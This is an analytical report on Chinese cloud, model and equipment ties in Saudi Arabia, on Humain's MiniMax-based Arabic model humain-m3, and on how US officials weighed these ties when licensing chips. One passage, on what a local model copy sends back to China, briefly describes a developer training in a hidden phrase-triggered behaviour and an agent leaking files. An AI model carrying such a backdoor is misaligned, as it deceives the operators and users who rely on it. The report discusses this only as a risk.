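Alibaba Cloud operates in Saudi Arabia through a joint venture with Saudi partners that serves businesses and government from two data centres, according to Arab News' *Alibaba Cloud selects KAFD as key launchpad*. (KAFD is the King Abdullah Financial District in Riyadh.) US rules are harder to apply to a joint venture than to a branch of a Chinese company, because the headquarters rule depends on where the ultimate parent is based. A Saudi-controlled venture might not count as Chinese, even if all of its cloud software comes from Alibaba.

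Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, announced a Saudi cloud region in February 2025. It planned two availability zones and more than $150 million of investment over several years, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Tencent Cloud launches first Middle East cloud region in Saudi Arabia* (2025). Later that year Dowson Tong, who heads Tencent's cloud business, said the business already served many Chinese companies investing in the kingdom. Tencent was also seeking approval to serve public bodies, according to Arab News' *Tencent Cloud accelerates Saudi expansion with new data region, AI services* (2025).

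Tencent has obtained a Saudi licence to serve clients in government and finance, according to Semafor's *Chinese tech companies plant deeper roots in Saudi Arabia* (2026). Xinhua (2026) reported that in August 2026 the digital freight company Trukker agreed to move its platform to Tencent's Saudi region and to use Tencent's AI coding tool, CodeBuddy.

The newest arrival is ByteDance, whose cloud business, BytePlus, announced its first public cloud region in the Middle East and Africa with the Saudi telecoms operator Mobily in September 2026. The Saudi communications ministry put their joint investment at more than $150 million in MCIT's *LEAP 2026 Day Two* (2026), while Ismail (2026) reported $120–150 million in *Mobily, BytePlus announce $120–150mn cloud investment in Saudi Arabia*.

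According to Xinhua, BytePlus will use Mobily's existing data centres and is targeting media, gaming and AI customers. Neither company has made clear who will own the servers. Ownership could affect whether the servers can contain advanced US chips, because US rules differ for Saudi and Chinese owners.

The deal between BytePlus and Mobily made up about 6% of the roughly $2.5 billion of investment that the ministry counted that day at LEAP, an annual technology conference in Riyadh. The US company Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Finland's Nokia also announced expansions in the kingdom. Semafor wrote that the Chinese deals might still attract notice in Washington, because the Trump administration had offered the Gulf advanced chips partly on terms meant to keep Chinese technology companies out.

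#### The housing company's partners

In June 2026 NHC Innovation, the technology arm of Saudi Arabia's state-owned National Housing Company, signed partnership agreements with Huawei, Lenovo and ByteDance in Shenzhen during a visit by the Saudi housing minister, according to Arab News' *Saudi NHC Innovation signs AI, smart-city partnerships with Huawei, Lenovo and ByteDance* (2026). Smart-city projects typically connect cameras, meters and traffic signals to software that analyses their data, so they can involve network equipment and cloud services as well as AI models.

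Less than three months later, NHC Innovation announced $880 million of data centres in Khuzam Digital Valley, with a target of 65 megawatts by 2033. The ministry named no equipment suppliers. NHC Innovation will need a licence if it wants advanced US chips for that site, and the officials reviewing its application will presumably ask what it agreed in Shenzhen. If it wants only ordinary servers, it could buy them from Lenovo far more easily.

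### DeepSeek at Aramco

In 2025 Aramco installed a DeepSeek model in its data centre in Dammam. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, became famous that January for a model that performed nearly as well as the best US models at a much lower reported cost. It publishes its models' parameters, so Aramco could run one without using a Chinese cloud service.

Questions typed into DeepSeek's own chatbot go to DeepSeek's servers in China, while those Aramco engineers put to the copy in Dammam go to Aramco, which is an important difference for an oil company. Aramco's tie to DeepSeek is limited to the model and gives DeepSeek no computing time.

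Humain's link with MiniMax is closer, because Humain did not simply download a finished model.

### humain-m3

On 3 September 2026, Humain launched humain-m3, an Arabic language model it had commissioned from MiniMax, according to Humain (2026). MiniMax is a Shanghai company founded in 2022 and listed in Hong Kong since January 2026. It based humain-m3 on MiniMax-M3, an open-weight model it had published three months earlier.

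Both models have about 428 billion parameters and use a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which large parts of the model consist of many smaller networks, called experts. A routing step picks a few experts for each token (a word or piece of a word). MiniMax puts M3's active parameters at about 23 billion, so only around 5% of the model is used for each token. The model therefore needs much less computation than its total size suggests, although the operator still has to keep all 428 billion parameters in memory.

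A single server can run the model. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 428 gigabytes. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 processors has about 2,300 gigabytes of fast memory, which leaves plenty of room for users' conversations. Humain would need more servers to handle more users, but it wouldn't need a giant cluster to offer the model.

To improve the model's Arabic, its developers trained it further on more than one trillion tokens of text originally written in Arabic rather than translated. The model could keep most of what M3 had learned about coding and reasoning while learning dialects, religious and legal vocabulary, and local knowledge.

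#### How good is it?

Humain reported an average of 89.37% across seven public Arabic tests, the highest among the models it compared. 华尔街见闻's *MiniMax M3“入籍”沙特* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, gives the other scores:

| Model | Average on seven Arabic tests |
|---|---|
| humain-m3 | 89.37% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 87.34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 87.30% |
| MiniMax-M3, before the Arabic training | about 80.3% |

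The nine-point gain over MiniMax-M3 is good evidence that the extra training worked. The two-point lead over the US models is less convincing, because Humain published the comparison itself and humain-m3 came first on only five of the seven tests. The Arabic tests also do not measure how well the model writes code or carries out long tasks.

Yicai Global's *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3* (2026) wrongly called humain-m3 the first large language model designed specifically for Arabic. Humain already had its own family of Arabic models, ALLAM, and developers in the UAE and Qatar had made others.

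#### Why start from a Chinese model?

Humain built on MiniMax's model partly for speed, since training a comparable model from scratch would have taken much longer than three months. Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, told Global Times (2026), a Chinese state-run newspaper, that quality was another reason, because the best Chinese open models had joined the global top tier. He also thought the deal marked a change in what Chinese AI companies export, from finished products such as chatbots to the foundation for another country's model.

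An open-weight model also protects its user from losing access. In June 2026 a US export control order led Anthropic to suspend access to its new model Fable 5 within days of its release, and the company restored it worldwide only in July. 华尔街见闻 argued that the episode reminded governments how quickly they could lose a model that runs on someone else's servers. No government can switch off a copy that Humain already holds, although Washington could still restrict the supply of chips that run it.

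Humain still did not have to choose a Chinese company. It has an agreement with France's Mistral AI, which also publishes open-weight models, to develop AI for Saudi Arabia and the wider region. Humain seems to want several model suppliers, including a Chinese one.

### Where did the training take place?

Nobody has disclosed where humain-m3's Arabic training took place or whose chips it used. Humain's announcement gives the number of tokens and the test results but does not name the data centre. Masdar X, a small Arabic technology site, wrote that the Saudi side supplied the money, computing power and Arabic data, but it gave no source, so the claim is weak evidence.

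The size of the job does little to narrow down where it ran. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, or about 1.4 × 10²³ operations for 23 billion active parameters and one trillion tokens. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. The job would take a little under 100,000 chip-hours, or about four days on 1,000 H100s. Experiments, failed runs and later safety training would add to the total. Even so, Humain could have found the capacity in Riyadh, and MiniMax could have found it in China or rented it in a third country.

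The training location matters because each possibility raises a different concern. If MiniMax's engineers did the training remotely on Humain's US chips, a Chinese company was using those chips, and US officials would want to know under what permission. If MiniMax did it in China, no chips licensed for Saudi Arabia were involved, but a trillion tokens of Arabic text probably went to Shanghai or were there already. Much of that text may come from public websites, in which case moving it hardly matters. Moving Saudi government records would matter more, though there is no report that the training data included any.

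A third arrangement would raise fewer problems. MiniMax could have given Humain the base model and training software, and Humain's staff could have run the training themselves. Humain said MiniMax "delivered" the model, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

### Which layer each tie belongs to

Humain offers humain-m3 through Humain Node, its platform for developers and companies. The hardware Humain has announced is American. Its AI cloud has Nvidia B300 systems, AMD processors connected by Cisco network equipment, and Qualcomm AI chips, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026). Humain has not said which of this hardware runs humain-m3.

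| Tie | Where the Chinese company sits | What others supply |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Cloud Riyadh | Cloud operator and model (Pangu); probably AI chips | Saudi carriers connect the customers |
| Huawei in 5G | Network equipment | Saudi carriers run the networks |
| Alibaba Cloud joint venture | Cloud operator, with Saudi partners | Saudi partners share ownership |
| Tencent Cloud | Cloud operator | Not disclosed |
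| BytePlus and Mobily | Cloud operator | Mobily supplies the data centres |
| DeepSeek at Aramco | Model | Aramco runs the machines |
| humain-m3 | Model | Humain runs the platform, with US chips in its data centres |

The layer affects how much the Chinese company can see and do. A cloud operator can install updates, suspend accounts, and often read data that customers have not encrypted with their own keys. A network equipment maker may have narrower access through maintenance. The developer of an open-weight model has no such access when someone else runs it.

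By this measure, Huawei's cloud gives a Chinese company more continuing influence inside Saudi Arabia than humain-m3 does. But humain-m3 may matter more to a US official deciding about Humain's chips, because it brings a Chinese developer into a working relationship with the company that holds the US licence, and it may run on the chips that the licence covers. Huawei's servers are in other buildings and belong to another company.

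### What does a local copy send back to China?

A model's weights are a long list of numbers. Software on the operator's server loads them and uses them to calculate a response to the user's question. The weights cannot open a connection to Shanghai, and the model would answer equally well on a machine with no internet access. When a user in Riyadh asks humain-m3 a question on Humain's servers, MiniMax does not receive the question or the answer unless somebody sends them.

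MiniMax also learns nothing about the chips from this and gains no right to use them. It could find out how its model performs on a B300 by renting one.

Information could still reach MiniMax in ordinary ways. Humain asked researchers and developers to test the preview and report problems, and it may pass their comments to MiniMax, which would have to fix the problems. MiniMax's engineers might log in to Humain's systems to help with a fault. The software around a model can also send usage data to its maker if the operator leaves that feature on. Humain can control these routes through contracts, access rules and network settings, and an outside auditor could check them.

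Humain planned to publish humain-m3's weights in October 2026, once safety training was complete, under MiniMax's community licence. MiniMax's terms would therefore govern what other companies may do with the weights, although Humain may have negotiated separate terms for itself.

A greater worry about a foreign model is how its developer has trained it to behave. The developer decides which questions the model refuses and how it describes disputed subjects, such as Taiwan. A developer could also train in a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular phrase, and testers who don't know the phrase might never find it. The risk is more serious when a company connects the model to tools. The weights can't transmit anything, but an AI agent that can read internal files and send email could leak a document. Nobody has reported such a hidden behaviour in humain-m3. The same worry applies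 to closed US models, whose weights a Saudi customer cannot inspect.

MiniMax gets money and a reputation from the arrangement, though neither side has published the price. Its shares rose by as much as 11.3% on the morning after the launch but closed only 1.8% higher, Yicai Global reported. The more lasting gain may be that Humain has a reason to return to MiniMax, since it would have to repeat the training and testing if it built its next Arabic model on another company's base.

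### A larger model in December

Humain may soon offer another Chinese model. In November 2026 its chief executive, Tareq Amin, promised that the world's largest open-weight model, with 3 trillion parameters, would be available in Saudi Arabia in December, according to *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027* (Alhamawi, 2026). He did not name the model.

The description resembles Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Beijing company Moonshot. Moonshot called it the world's largest open-weight system when it unveiled the model in July, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). Amin could have rounded up, or he could have meant a newer model from Moonshot or another developer. Humain also said that it would own its whole AI system and build it in the kingdom, which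 fits a Saudi-made model better than a downloaded one. Humain has not named the model, so the link to Moonshot is a guess.

### Reaction in Washington

No US official or member of Congress appears to have commented publicly on humain-m3. Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) gives the outlet's own assessment that the launch was a sign the kingdom was deepening its AI ties with China while pursuing large US partnerships.

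The closest thing to a reaction came five weeks before the launch, on 29 July 2026, when Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS. Cotton was worried about US companies that rely on Chinese models. He asked for tighter export controls and broader limits on government contractors' use of such models, according to IANS's *US senator warns against Chinese AI models*. He also argued that US technology should become the global standard. That goal is hard to reconcile with a Saudi state company building its Arabic model on a Chinese one, even if the model runs only on American chips.

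## What did Saudi companies promise Washington about China?

The chief executives of two Saudi companies have publicly promised to limit their dealings with China. Amit Midha of Alat told Bloomberg in May 2024 that the company would divest if its Chinese partnerships became a problem for the United States. Tareq Amin of Humain told Bloomberg in October 2025 that his company would never buy equipment from Huawei. Amin said US officials had also received detailed guarantees, but Humain has not published them.

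Press accounts mention two other undertakings, on weaker evidence.

| Who and when | What they said they would do | Condition | How it is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midha, for Alat, May 2024 | Divest from China | If the partnerships became a problem for the US | Interview |
| Amin, for Humain, October 2025 | Never buy Huawei equipment | None stated | Interview |
| Humain and the data centre developer DataVolt, 2025 | Keep Chinese companies from using their data centres | Not known | Secondhand account |
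| Saudi government, 2025 | Keep Chinese-made chips in separate data centres from US ones | Not known | Secondhand account of a proposal |

### Alat's offer to divest

Midha said in an interview at the Milken Institute Global Conference that the US had so far asked for manufacturing and supply chains to be kept completely separate (The Japan Times, 8 May 2024). He said that if the partnerships with China "would become a problem for the US, we will divest".

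The news story paraphrased this as a promise that Saudi Arabia would divest if the US asked, which is broader than what Midha said. He said "we", and he ran one PIF company, with no authority over Aramco, Prosperity7 or the rest of PIF.

Midha also didn't say who would decide that a partnership had become a problem. Dahua was already on the US Entity List when Alat signed a partnership with it. If being on the list counted as a problem, Alat should already have been pulling out, so Midha presumably meant he would wait for US officials to object to him directly.

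It is also unclear what Alat would have had to give up. Divesting normally means selling an investment, but Alat had no shares in Dahua to sell. Its deal with Lenovo later that month combined bonds with plans for a factory. Alat could sell the bonds and truthfully say that it had divested, while Lenovo went on making computers in the kingdom. That would satisfy an official worried about Saudi money, but not one worried about Lenovo's engineers working near a US company's technology.

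#### Separate supply chains, or a choice?

Bloomberg had also reported a tougher US position than the one Midha described. According to its story, which TIME republished, US officials had told the Saudis that they needed to choose between Chinese and American technology as they built up a semiconductor industry. The demand was part of wider national security talks.

These are different requests. If the US only wanted separation, Alat could work with a Chinese company in one plant and an American one in another, as long as the two shared no suppliers or production lines. If it wanted a choice, the Saudis would have to build their chip industry on only one country's technology. Both accounts could be accurate, because officials may have asked Alat for separation while pressing the Saudi government to choose. Midha's "so far" suggests he expected US officials to ask for more.

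Midha was also trying to win American partners, and an offer to leave China would have reassured them. The US had recently asked the Abu Dhabi company G42 to give up Chinese technology, and Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42. Midha said Alat would announce partnerships with two US technology companies by the end of June and invest alongside a US investment firm, but he did not name any of them.

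A few months later, Edward Byrne, the new president of the Saudi university KAUST, also sided with the US over China, according to GZERO Media's *A Saudi tech institute chooses the US over China*. KAUST's researchers depend on chips from Nvidia and AMD.

Midha's promise did not cover the Saudi fund Prosperity7's investment in Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, which became public in the same month as his interview. US officials were reportedly slowing AI chip exports to the Middle East at the time, according to Al-Monitor's *US reportedly slows AI chip exports to Mideast as Saudi Arabia turns* (2024).

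#### What became of the offer

There is no public evidence that the US ever asked Alat to divest. Alat completed the Lenovo deal in January 2025, eight months after the interview, and nobody has reported that it sold the bonds or ended the Dahua partnership. US officials may have raised the matter privately and then dropped it. They may also have had less reason to press Alat once PIF launched Humain, which wanted the chips that most concerned US officials.

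Martin (2026) reports in *Saudi's $100 billion electronics fund removes head, drops chip ambitions* that PIF dismissed Midha early in 2026 during a review of the kingdom's spending, and that Alat dropped its plans to invest in semiconductor production. People familiar with the matter told Martin that Alat had tried several times to invest in chipmakers and bring chip plants to the kingdom. They blamed the failures on competition from other countries and did not mention Alat's Chinese partners or US pressure.

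An Alat spokesperson confirmed that Muhammad Aldawood, PIF's head of industrials and mining, had become acting chief executive, and said the company's operations and partnerships "remain firmly in place". That presumably includes its partnerships with Chinese companies.

Alat now has less reason to act on Midha's offer. It was willing to leave its Chinese partners partly because it wanted American ones in chipmaking, and it no longer has a chip plan. The US still has some influence, because Alat is moving resources meant for chips to the kingdom's plan to become a data centre hub, and the most advanced data centres need US processors. But Aldawood does not appear to have repeated the offer. If Alat takes cash when its Lenovo bonds fall due, its financial stake in the company may end without any American request.

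### Humain's guarantees

Humain had more to lose from a US refusal than Alat did, because its business depends on advanced chips. In August 2025 Amin told Semafor he was "fairly confident" that Humain had the right structure in place to get them after President Trump's visit. He said the timing depended on "the governance and the protocols and the approval of the US government", according to Capacity's *How Humain plans to use US chips in new Saudi Arabia AI* (2025).

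By late October the US had still not granted the licences. In an interview at the Future Investment Initiative, an investment conference in Riyadh, Amin said Humain had given US officials detailed guarantees, including that it would not buy equipment from Huawei. "In our case, I will never do that," he said, according to Bloomberg Law's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech in Bid for US* (2025). The US approved chips for Humain about three weeks later.

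*Humain plans not to use Huawei chips to gain U.S. approval* summarises Amin's remarks at greater length, but its details are less certain because the article is a repost by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. According to the article, concern about China was part of the reason for the delay. Amin said he had shared Humain's security plans with US officials in what he called a defence package, and that this was all he could do as chief executive of a private entity.

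PIF owned Humain and the crown prince chaired it, so "private entity" is an odd description of the company. But the term describes the limits of Amin's authority fairly well, because he could promise how Humain would guard its servers but not what Aramco or a Saudi ministry would buy.

The package may include commitments on staff, inspections and resale, but Humain has not publicly made any as specific as the one on Huawei.

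#### Chinese customers

Humain may also have promised to turn away Chinese customers. Tech Report, a technology news site, wrote that Humain and DataVolt insisted Chinese companies would not use their data centres, but this account is secondhand and the exact promise is uncertain.

A promise about customers would be more useful to Washington than one about Huawei. Semafor reported that only about 1% of Humain's customers for AI processing were in Saudi Arabia in August 2025. The wording would matter, because a ban on "Chinese companies" might not cover a Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore or a European reseller with clients in Beijing. It might or might not cover MiniMax engineers logging in to train a model that Humain had ordered.

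#### PIF and the Saudi government

Tech Report wrote that the Saudi government had proposed putting Chinese-made chips in separate data centres from US ones, though no official had confirmed this. Midha had described a similar separation in 2024. The arrangement would have left the kingdom free to buy from Huawei as well as US suppliers, even if Humain did not buy from Huawei.

PIF appears to have promised nothing in public about its Chinese investments. In November 2025, just after the crown prince visited Washington, one of the fund's American public relations advisers emailed a contact a summary of its US deals, which the advisers later filed with the US Justice Department. She wrote that about 40% of PIF's international investments, worth more than $170 billion, were in the United States (Surbey, 2025). She listed Humain's plans with Nvidia, Amazon, AMD and others, and did not mention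 China. This is weak evidence, because a promotional email would be unlikely to discuss China, but the fund was trying to impress Americans with its investments in their country and did not offer to invest less in China.

No Saudi minister appears to have made a public promise like Amin's either.

### What does the Huawei promise cover?

Bloomberg Law reported that Humain would not buy Huawei "equipment", a term that would cover routers, storage and ordinary servers as well as AI chips. The MEXC article also describes a narrower promise to keep Huawei's Ascend AI chips out of Humain's infrastructure.

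The narrower version would add very little to what US rules already required. BIS had warned against using Ascend chips five months before Amin spoke. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2025) read the warning as prohibiting everyone, American or not, from using, selling or financing them. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* describes it more cautiously, as an alert to the risks. On either reading, Humain would have taken a serious legal risk by buying Ascend chips, even without Amin's promise.

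The broader version of the promise restricts Humain more, because the guidance on AI chips does not stop a Saudi company from buying a Huawei router. It was still fairly easy to make, since Humain planned to build with American hardware anyway. But it weakened Humain's bargaining position, because Amin can no longer tell Washington very convincingly that the company will go to Huawei if it can't have Nvidia.

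#### What it leaves out

Amin's promise, as Bloomberg reported it, covers only purchases. Humain could therefore have acquired Huawei servers among the assets Aramco contributed to it without breaking the promise, though nobody has reported that those assets included any. It is also unclear whether the promise covers renting capacity from Huawei Cloud.

Amin's promise of "no Huawei" did not cover Chinese models or commit Humain to breaking with China. Humain therefore kept the promise when it commissioned its Arabic model from MiniMax less than a year after his interview. Amin told Martin (2026), in *The 'Switzerland' of AI*, that he wanted Humain to be a marketplace for open-weight models, "a Switzerland for open models". Asked about the US cutting off access to some of its own models, he said open-weight models were his short-term strategy for guaranteeing sovereignty. Amin wants to reassure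 Washington about hardware while making Humain less dependent on American models.

The promise does not cover investments either. According to Hancock (2026), in *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment as the kingdom reins in fiscal*, Humain plans a venture capital fund of at least $10 billion, and Amin said it would back only companies that commit to using Saudi data centres for part of their computing or to employing people in the kingdom. If the fund invested in a Chinese AI developer on those terms, Humain could gain a Chinese customer. Humain has announced no such plan, but a promise about Huawei would not prevent it.

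Humain's promise also doesn't bind other Saudi buyers. The Washington Institute, a US think tank, pointed out that in September 2026 Humain announced deals with US companies while other Saudi companies signed with Chinese ones, including Mobily's agreement with BytePlus. The promise doesn't bind Aramco either, even though Aramco is now one of Humain's owners. Amin can't bind his own shareholders, so Aramco could buy Huawei equipment for its own data centres without breaking Humain's promise. Fortune (2025) noted that Aramco was already vocal about its use of Chinese AI models when the US approved Humain's chips.

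### How a promise becomes a licence condition

A statement to a reporter has almost no legal force under US export rules. If Humain bought Huawei routers, BIS could count the purchase against its next license application, but it could not fine Humain for breaking a promise made to Bloomberg.

A written assurance to BIS is more serious. US export rules treat statements made to BIS in connection with a licence as remaining in effect, so anyone who makes one must report a material change in the facts or in their intentions. If the papers supporting the chip applications included the no-Huawei guarantee, Humain would have to tell BIS if it no longer intended to keep it. There might later be a dispute over what Amin said if he gave the guarantee only in a meeting.

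Licence conditions are firmer still, because breaching one violates US law. The American chip companies apply for the licences, and BIS can approve an application on condition that the Saudi buyer does or avoids certain things. The exporter must then tell the buyer in writing which conditions apply to it. If there is a breach, BIS can impose penalties, revoke the licence or cut the buyer off from other US technology.

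The US attached security and reporting conditions to its November 2025 approval, according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. It has not published them, so it is unknown whether they include Amin's guarantee. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged Washington to make the requirements public. That would help other Gulf buyers prepare their applications and let outsiders check whether Humain is meeting its obligations. Officials have some reason to keep parts secret, because a detailed security plan would also help thieves.

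#### What the licences might say

A month before the approval, *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said Saudi licences were expected to ban Chinese-origin technology and personnel and to require US-approved logging, audits and a right for the US to inspect. These terms would fill most of the gaps in Amin's public promise.

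A ban on "Chinese-origin technology" could cover only Chinese hardware, or it could also cover Humain's Arabic model, humain-m3, which MiniMax built. Under the wider ban, Humain could not run the model on its licensed chips without permission. Humain launched the model openly, which makes it more likely that the ban is narrower, that BIS agreed to the model, or that no such term exists. Humain could also be running it on other hardware.

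In May 2025, US negotiators were discussing a provision that went further than company promises: the US government would control access to Saudi data centres that use American chips, according to people quoted in Gulf News' *US to boost Saudi AI chip access even as China issues linger*. It was unclear who would get access or on what terms. Such a provision would let Washington refuse customers itself instead of relying on Humain's promises about them. Neither government has said whether they kept the idea.

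### What would make the promises enforceable?

Amin's promise, "I will never do that", would need much more detail to be enforceable. An enforceable version might say that Humain, its subsidiaries and its contractors will not buy, rent, accept or operate Huawei equipment at any site with licensed chips, that US officials may inspect those sites at short notice, and that shipments will stop if inspectors find any Huawei equipment. An inspector could check most of this by walking through the building and reading the labels on the machines.

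Promises about customers are harder to check, because a server looks the same whoever is using it. Humain would have to identify each customer's ultimate owner, record who used which chips, and let outsiders examine those records. In February 2026, G42 announced plans for a voluntary system of this kind, with cryptographic tracking of chips and checks on end users, according to *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work in field of AI* (Combs, 2026). A voluntary promise can therefore be fairly easy to verify if the company gives others the means to check it.

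Chavez argues that licence conditions give the US only a limited view of how a data centre operates over time, and that revoking a licence is costly and comes after the damage is done. He also describes "drift", in which an operator adds a few thousand chips, then more power and cooling, then another building. Each change seems to comply with the rules, but together they produce a site that US officials never reviewed.

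Companies can also enforce promises through private contracts. Chavez reports that Microsoft's 2024 agreement with G42 provides for financial penalties, arbitration in London and a joint compliance committee meant to meet every quarter. He found no equivalent agreement for Humain's deals with Nvidia or Amazon. Enforcing such a contract would still depend on an American company being willing to penalise a large customer, and the company might prefer to settle quietly.

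For now, Humain's need for more chips is probably the best reason to expect it to keep its promises. Humain wants 400,000 chips by 2030, according to the MEXC article. The November 2025 approval covered less than a tenth of that, and Humain would need further US approvals for the rest. Washington's influence would weaken as Humain's stock of chips grew, because Washington can block new chips much more easily than it can recover those already delivered.

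Alat's promise is harder to enforce in this way, because a condition on Humain's chips would not automatically bind another PIF company. The US could ask PIF for a written commitment covering all the companies it controls, and refuse Humain's next licence if PIF broke that commitment. PIF would have to weigh Humain's chips against its freedom to invest in China. Aramco would need to sign separately, because PIF does not control it.

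American shareholders could provide another check on Humain. Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates told Hancock that Humain was bringing in outside investors partly to prepare for an arrangement with Washington like G42's. An American investor with a board seat might notice a forbidden customer or supplier before an inspector did. It would also lose money if BIS stopped the chips, which gives it good reason to prevent a breach but some reason not to report one.

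## How did US officials weigh these ties when they approved chips for Humain?

US officials negotiated with Saudi Arabia for months before they approved chips for Humain, and the risk that China would benefit was one of the main subjects. They refused a Saudi suggestion to install US chips in buildings with Huawei hardware, and the agreements they reached reportedly include terms against diverting the chips. There is no public evidence that US officials asked Aramco's venture fund to sell its stake in Zhipu, Alat to end its deal with Lenovo, or Aramco to reduce its business in China.

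Government documents and testimony are the strongest evidence about the decision, but officials gave few reasons in them. Outsiders know about the negotiations mostly from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. Anything missing from both the official record and these accounts can only be inferred from the order of events.

### The deals of May 2025

When President Trump visited Riyadh on 13 May 2025, he announced a Saudi commitment to invest $600 billion in the United States, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). Nvidia said it would ship 18,000 advanced chips to the newly launched Humain for a 500-megawatt data centre. AMD announced a $10 billion partnership with Humain, and Amazon and Humain planned to invest more than $5 billion in an "AI zone" in the kingdom, according to Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025).

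None of these announcements gave Humain a licence, so the Commerce Department still had to approve the sales. BIS issued new guidance the same week, and a department official told Axios that it was meant to stop US adversaries from using workarounds to get American chips.

US negotiators' two main worries about Saudi Arabia were that China might divert shipments of chips and that Chinese companies might use the chips through the cloud, according to McNamee's *Trump administration readies Saudi AI chip deal*, which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting. Saudi investments in Chinese companies were not among the core concerns that Bloomberg's sources described.

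David Sacks, the White House AI adviser and one of the leading US negotiators, thought the danger was small. "Diffusion is not a risk with a friend like Saudi Arabia at all," he told an investment forum in Riyadh, according to Economy Middle East's *U.S. seeks stronger tech ties with Saudi Arabia, Middle East partners*. Bloomberg reported nearly the same words as a comment on chips ending up in China, but Sacks had just been criticising the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, so he may have meant the spread of US technology in general.

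He was clearer about smuggling, saying that someone could visit the data centre and count the server racks to check that the chips were still there. This count would not detect remote access to the chips.

### The dispute inside the administration

Some of Sacks's colleagues thought he was moving too fast. *Trump's Rush To Cut AI Deals In Saudi Arabia, UAE Opens Rift*, a Bloomberg story republished by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, drew on anonymous interviews with nearly a dozen people about the internal discussions. They said the Saudi and Emirati accords already contained "high-level language" barring Chinese firms from using the chips. Several senior officials thought this language was too vague and wanted legally binding provisions before the deals were announced.

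The same people described the clearest known case of US officials responding to a Saudi tie with China. During the talks, Saudi officials suggested that they might install US chips in facilities containing Huawei hardware, though not Huawei's AI chips. The US delegation rejected the idea in the meeting, but Sacks later suggested that his colleagues at least evaluate it.

Some officials took this as a request for a technical assessment of the security risk. Others thought Sacks was dismissing the reasons for keeping Huawei out. The question was partly technical, since a Huawei storage cabinet in another room is a smaller risk than a Huawei switch carrying the cluster's traffic. But some officials would not have accepted Huawei equipment of any kind. NDTV reported that the accord did not include the idea.

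Sacks argued that refusing to sell chips to the Gulf states would help China more than selling them would. On 20 May, soon after the trip, he warned that the US would "create a Huawei Belt and Road" if it turned these countries away, according to Fox Business' *Trump's AI czar says it's 'very important' to partner with Middle East*. (The Belt and Road is China's programme of building infrastructure abroad.) He also wrote on X that rejection would drive them "into China's arms", the German broadcaster DW reported. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, shared Sacks's view that China was catching up in chipmaking.

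His opponents believed that the US lead was still large. They argued that as long as other countries preferred American chips to Chinese ones, Washington could demand concessions and firm security promises before approving any sales.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs BIS, said on 12 June 2025 that Huawei could make only 200,000 Ascend AI chips that year and would deliver most of them within China, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). The US later approved the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia chips for Humain. An order of that size from Huawei would have taken more than a sixth of its output for the year, and the chips would have been weaker than Nvidia's. Kessler also warned against "a false sense of security", because China was catching up quickly.

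Huawei had approached Saudi Arabia and the UAE about selling them AI chips, though not its most advanced ones, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Middle East Eye's *US officials do not want to sell advanced AI chips to company*. So Sacks was right that the Saudis had another possible supplier. But Huawei probably could not have filled the orders that Humain announced in May, let alone supplied the hundreds of thousands of chips Humain wants by 2030.

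According to NDTV, some senior administration officials questioned whether it was wise to ship so many chips to any foreign country, a concern that had little to do with China. Vice President JD Vance had promised in February that the most powerful AI systems would be built in the United States.

### Objections in Congress

Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, objected on the day Trump reached Riyadh. He was concerned that China could obtain chips sent to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmaker Criticizes Possible Chip Exports to UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2025). Two days later, members of both parties on the same committee introduced the Chip Security Act. The bill would make the Commerce Department require a way to verify the location of advanced chips, and would require chipmakers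 to report any chips they learn have been diverted.

On 16 May, Krishnamoorthi joined Representative Jim Himes and five Democratic senators in a longer statement, *Warner, Coons, Shaheen, Reed, Kelly, Himes, Krishnamoorthi on Trump’s Middle East AI* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025). They said the deals lacked "credible security assurances". They also rejected the argument that China would supply the chips if the US did not, saying that China made fewer chips in total than the deals offered. They accused only one buyer by name of working with China, the Emirati company G42, and did not mention Humain.

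Eight Democratic senators, including Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio on 19 May. They said that Saudi Arabia and the UAE had worked with Huawei, held joint exercises with China's armed forces and built relationships with Chinese military universities (Senate Democrats, 2025). They feared that the Chinese military could train models in Gulf data centres for use against American troops.

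The critics did not discuss Saudi Arabia's commercial ties with China in detail. Zhipu, Lenovo and Aramco appear in neither the statement of 16 May nor the senators' letter. Both groups of Democrats also made arguments unrelated to China, including that the sales would leave American companies short of chips and encourage them to build data centres abroad.

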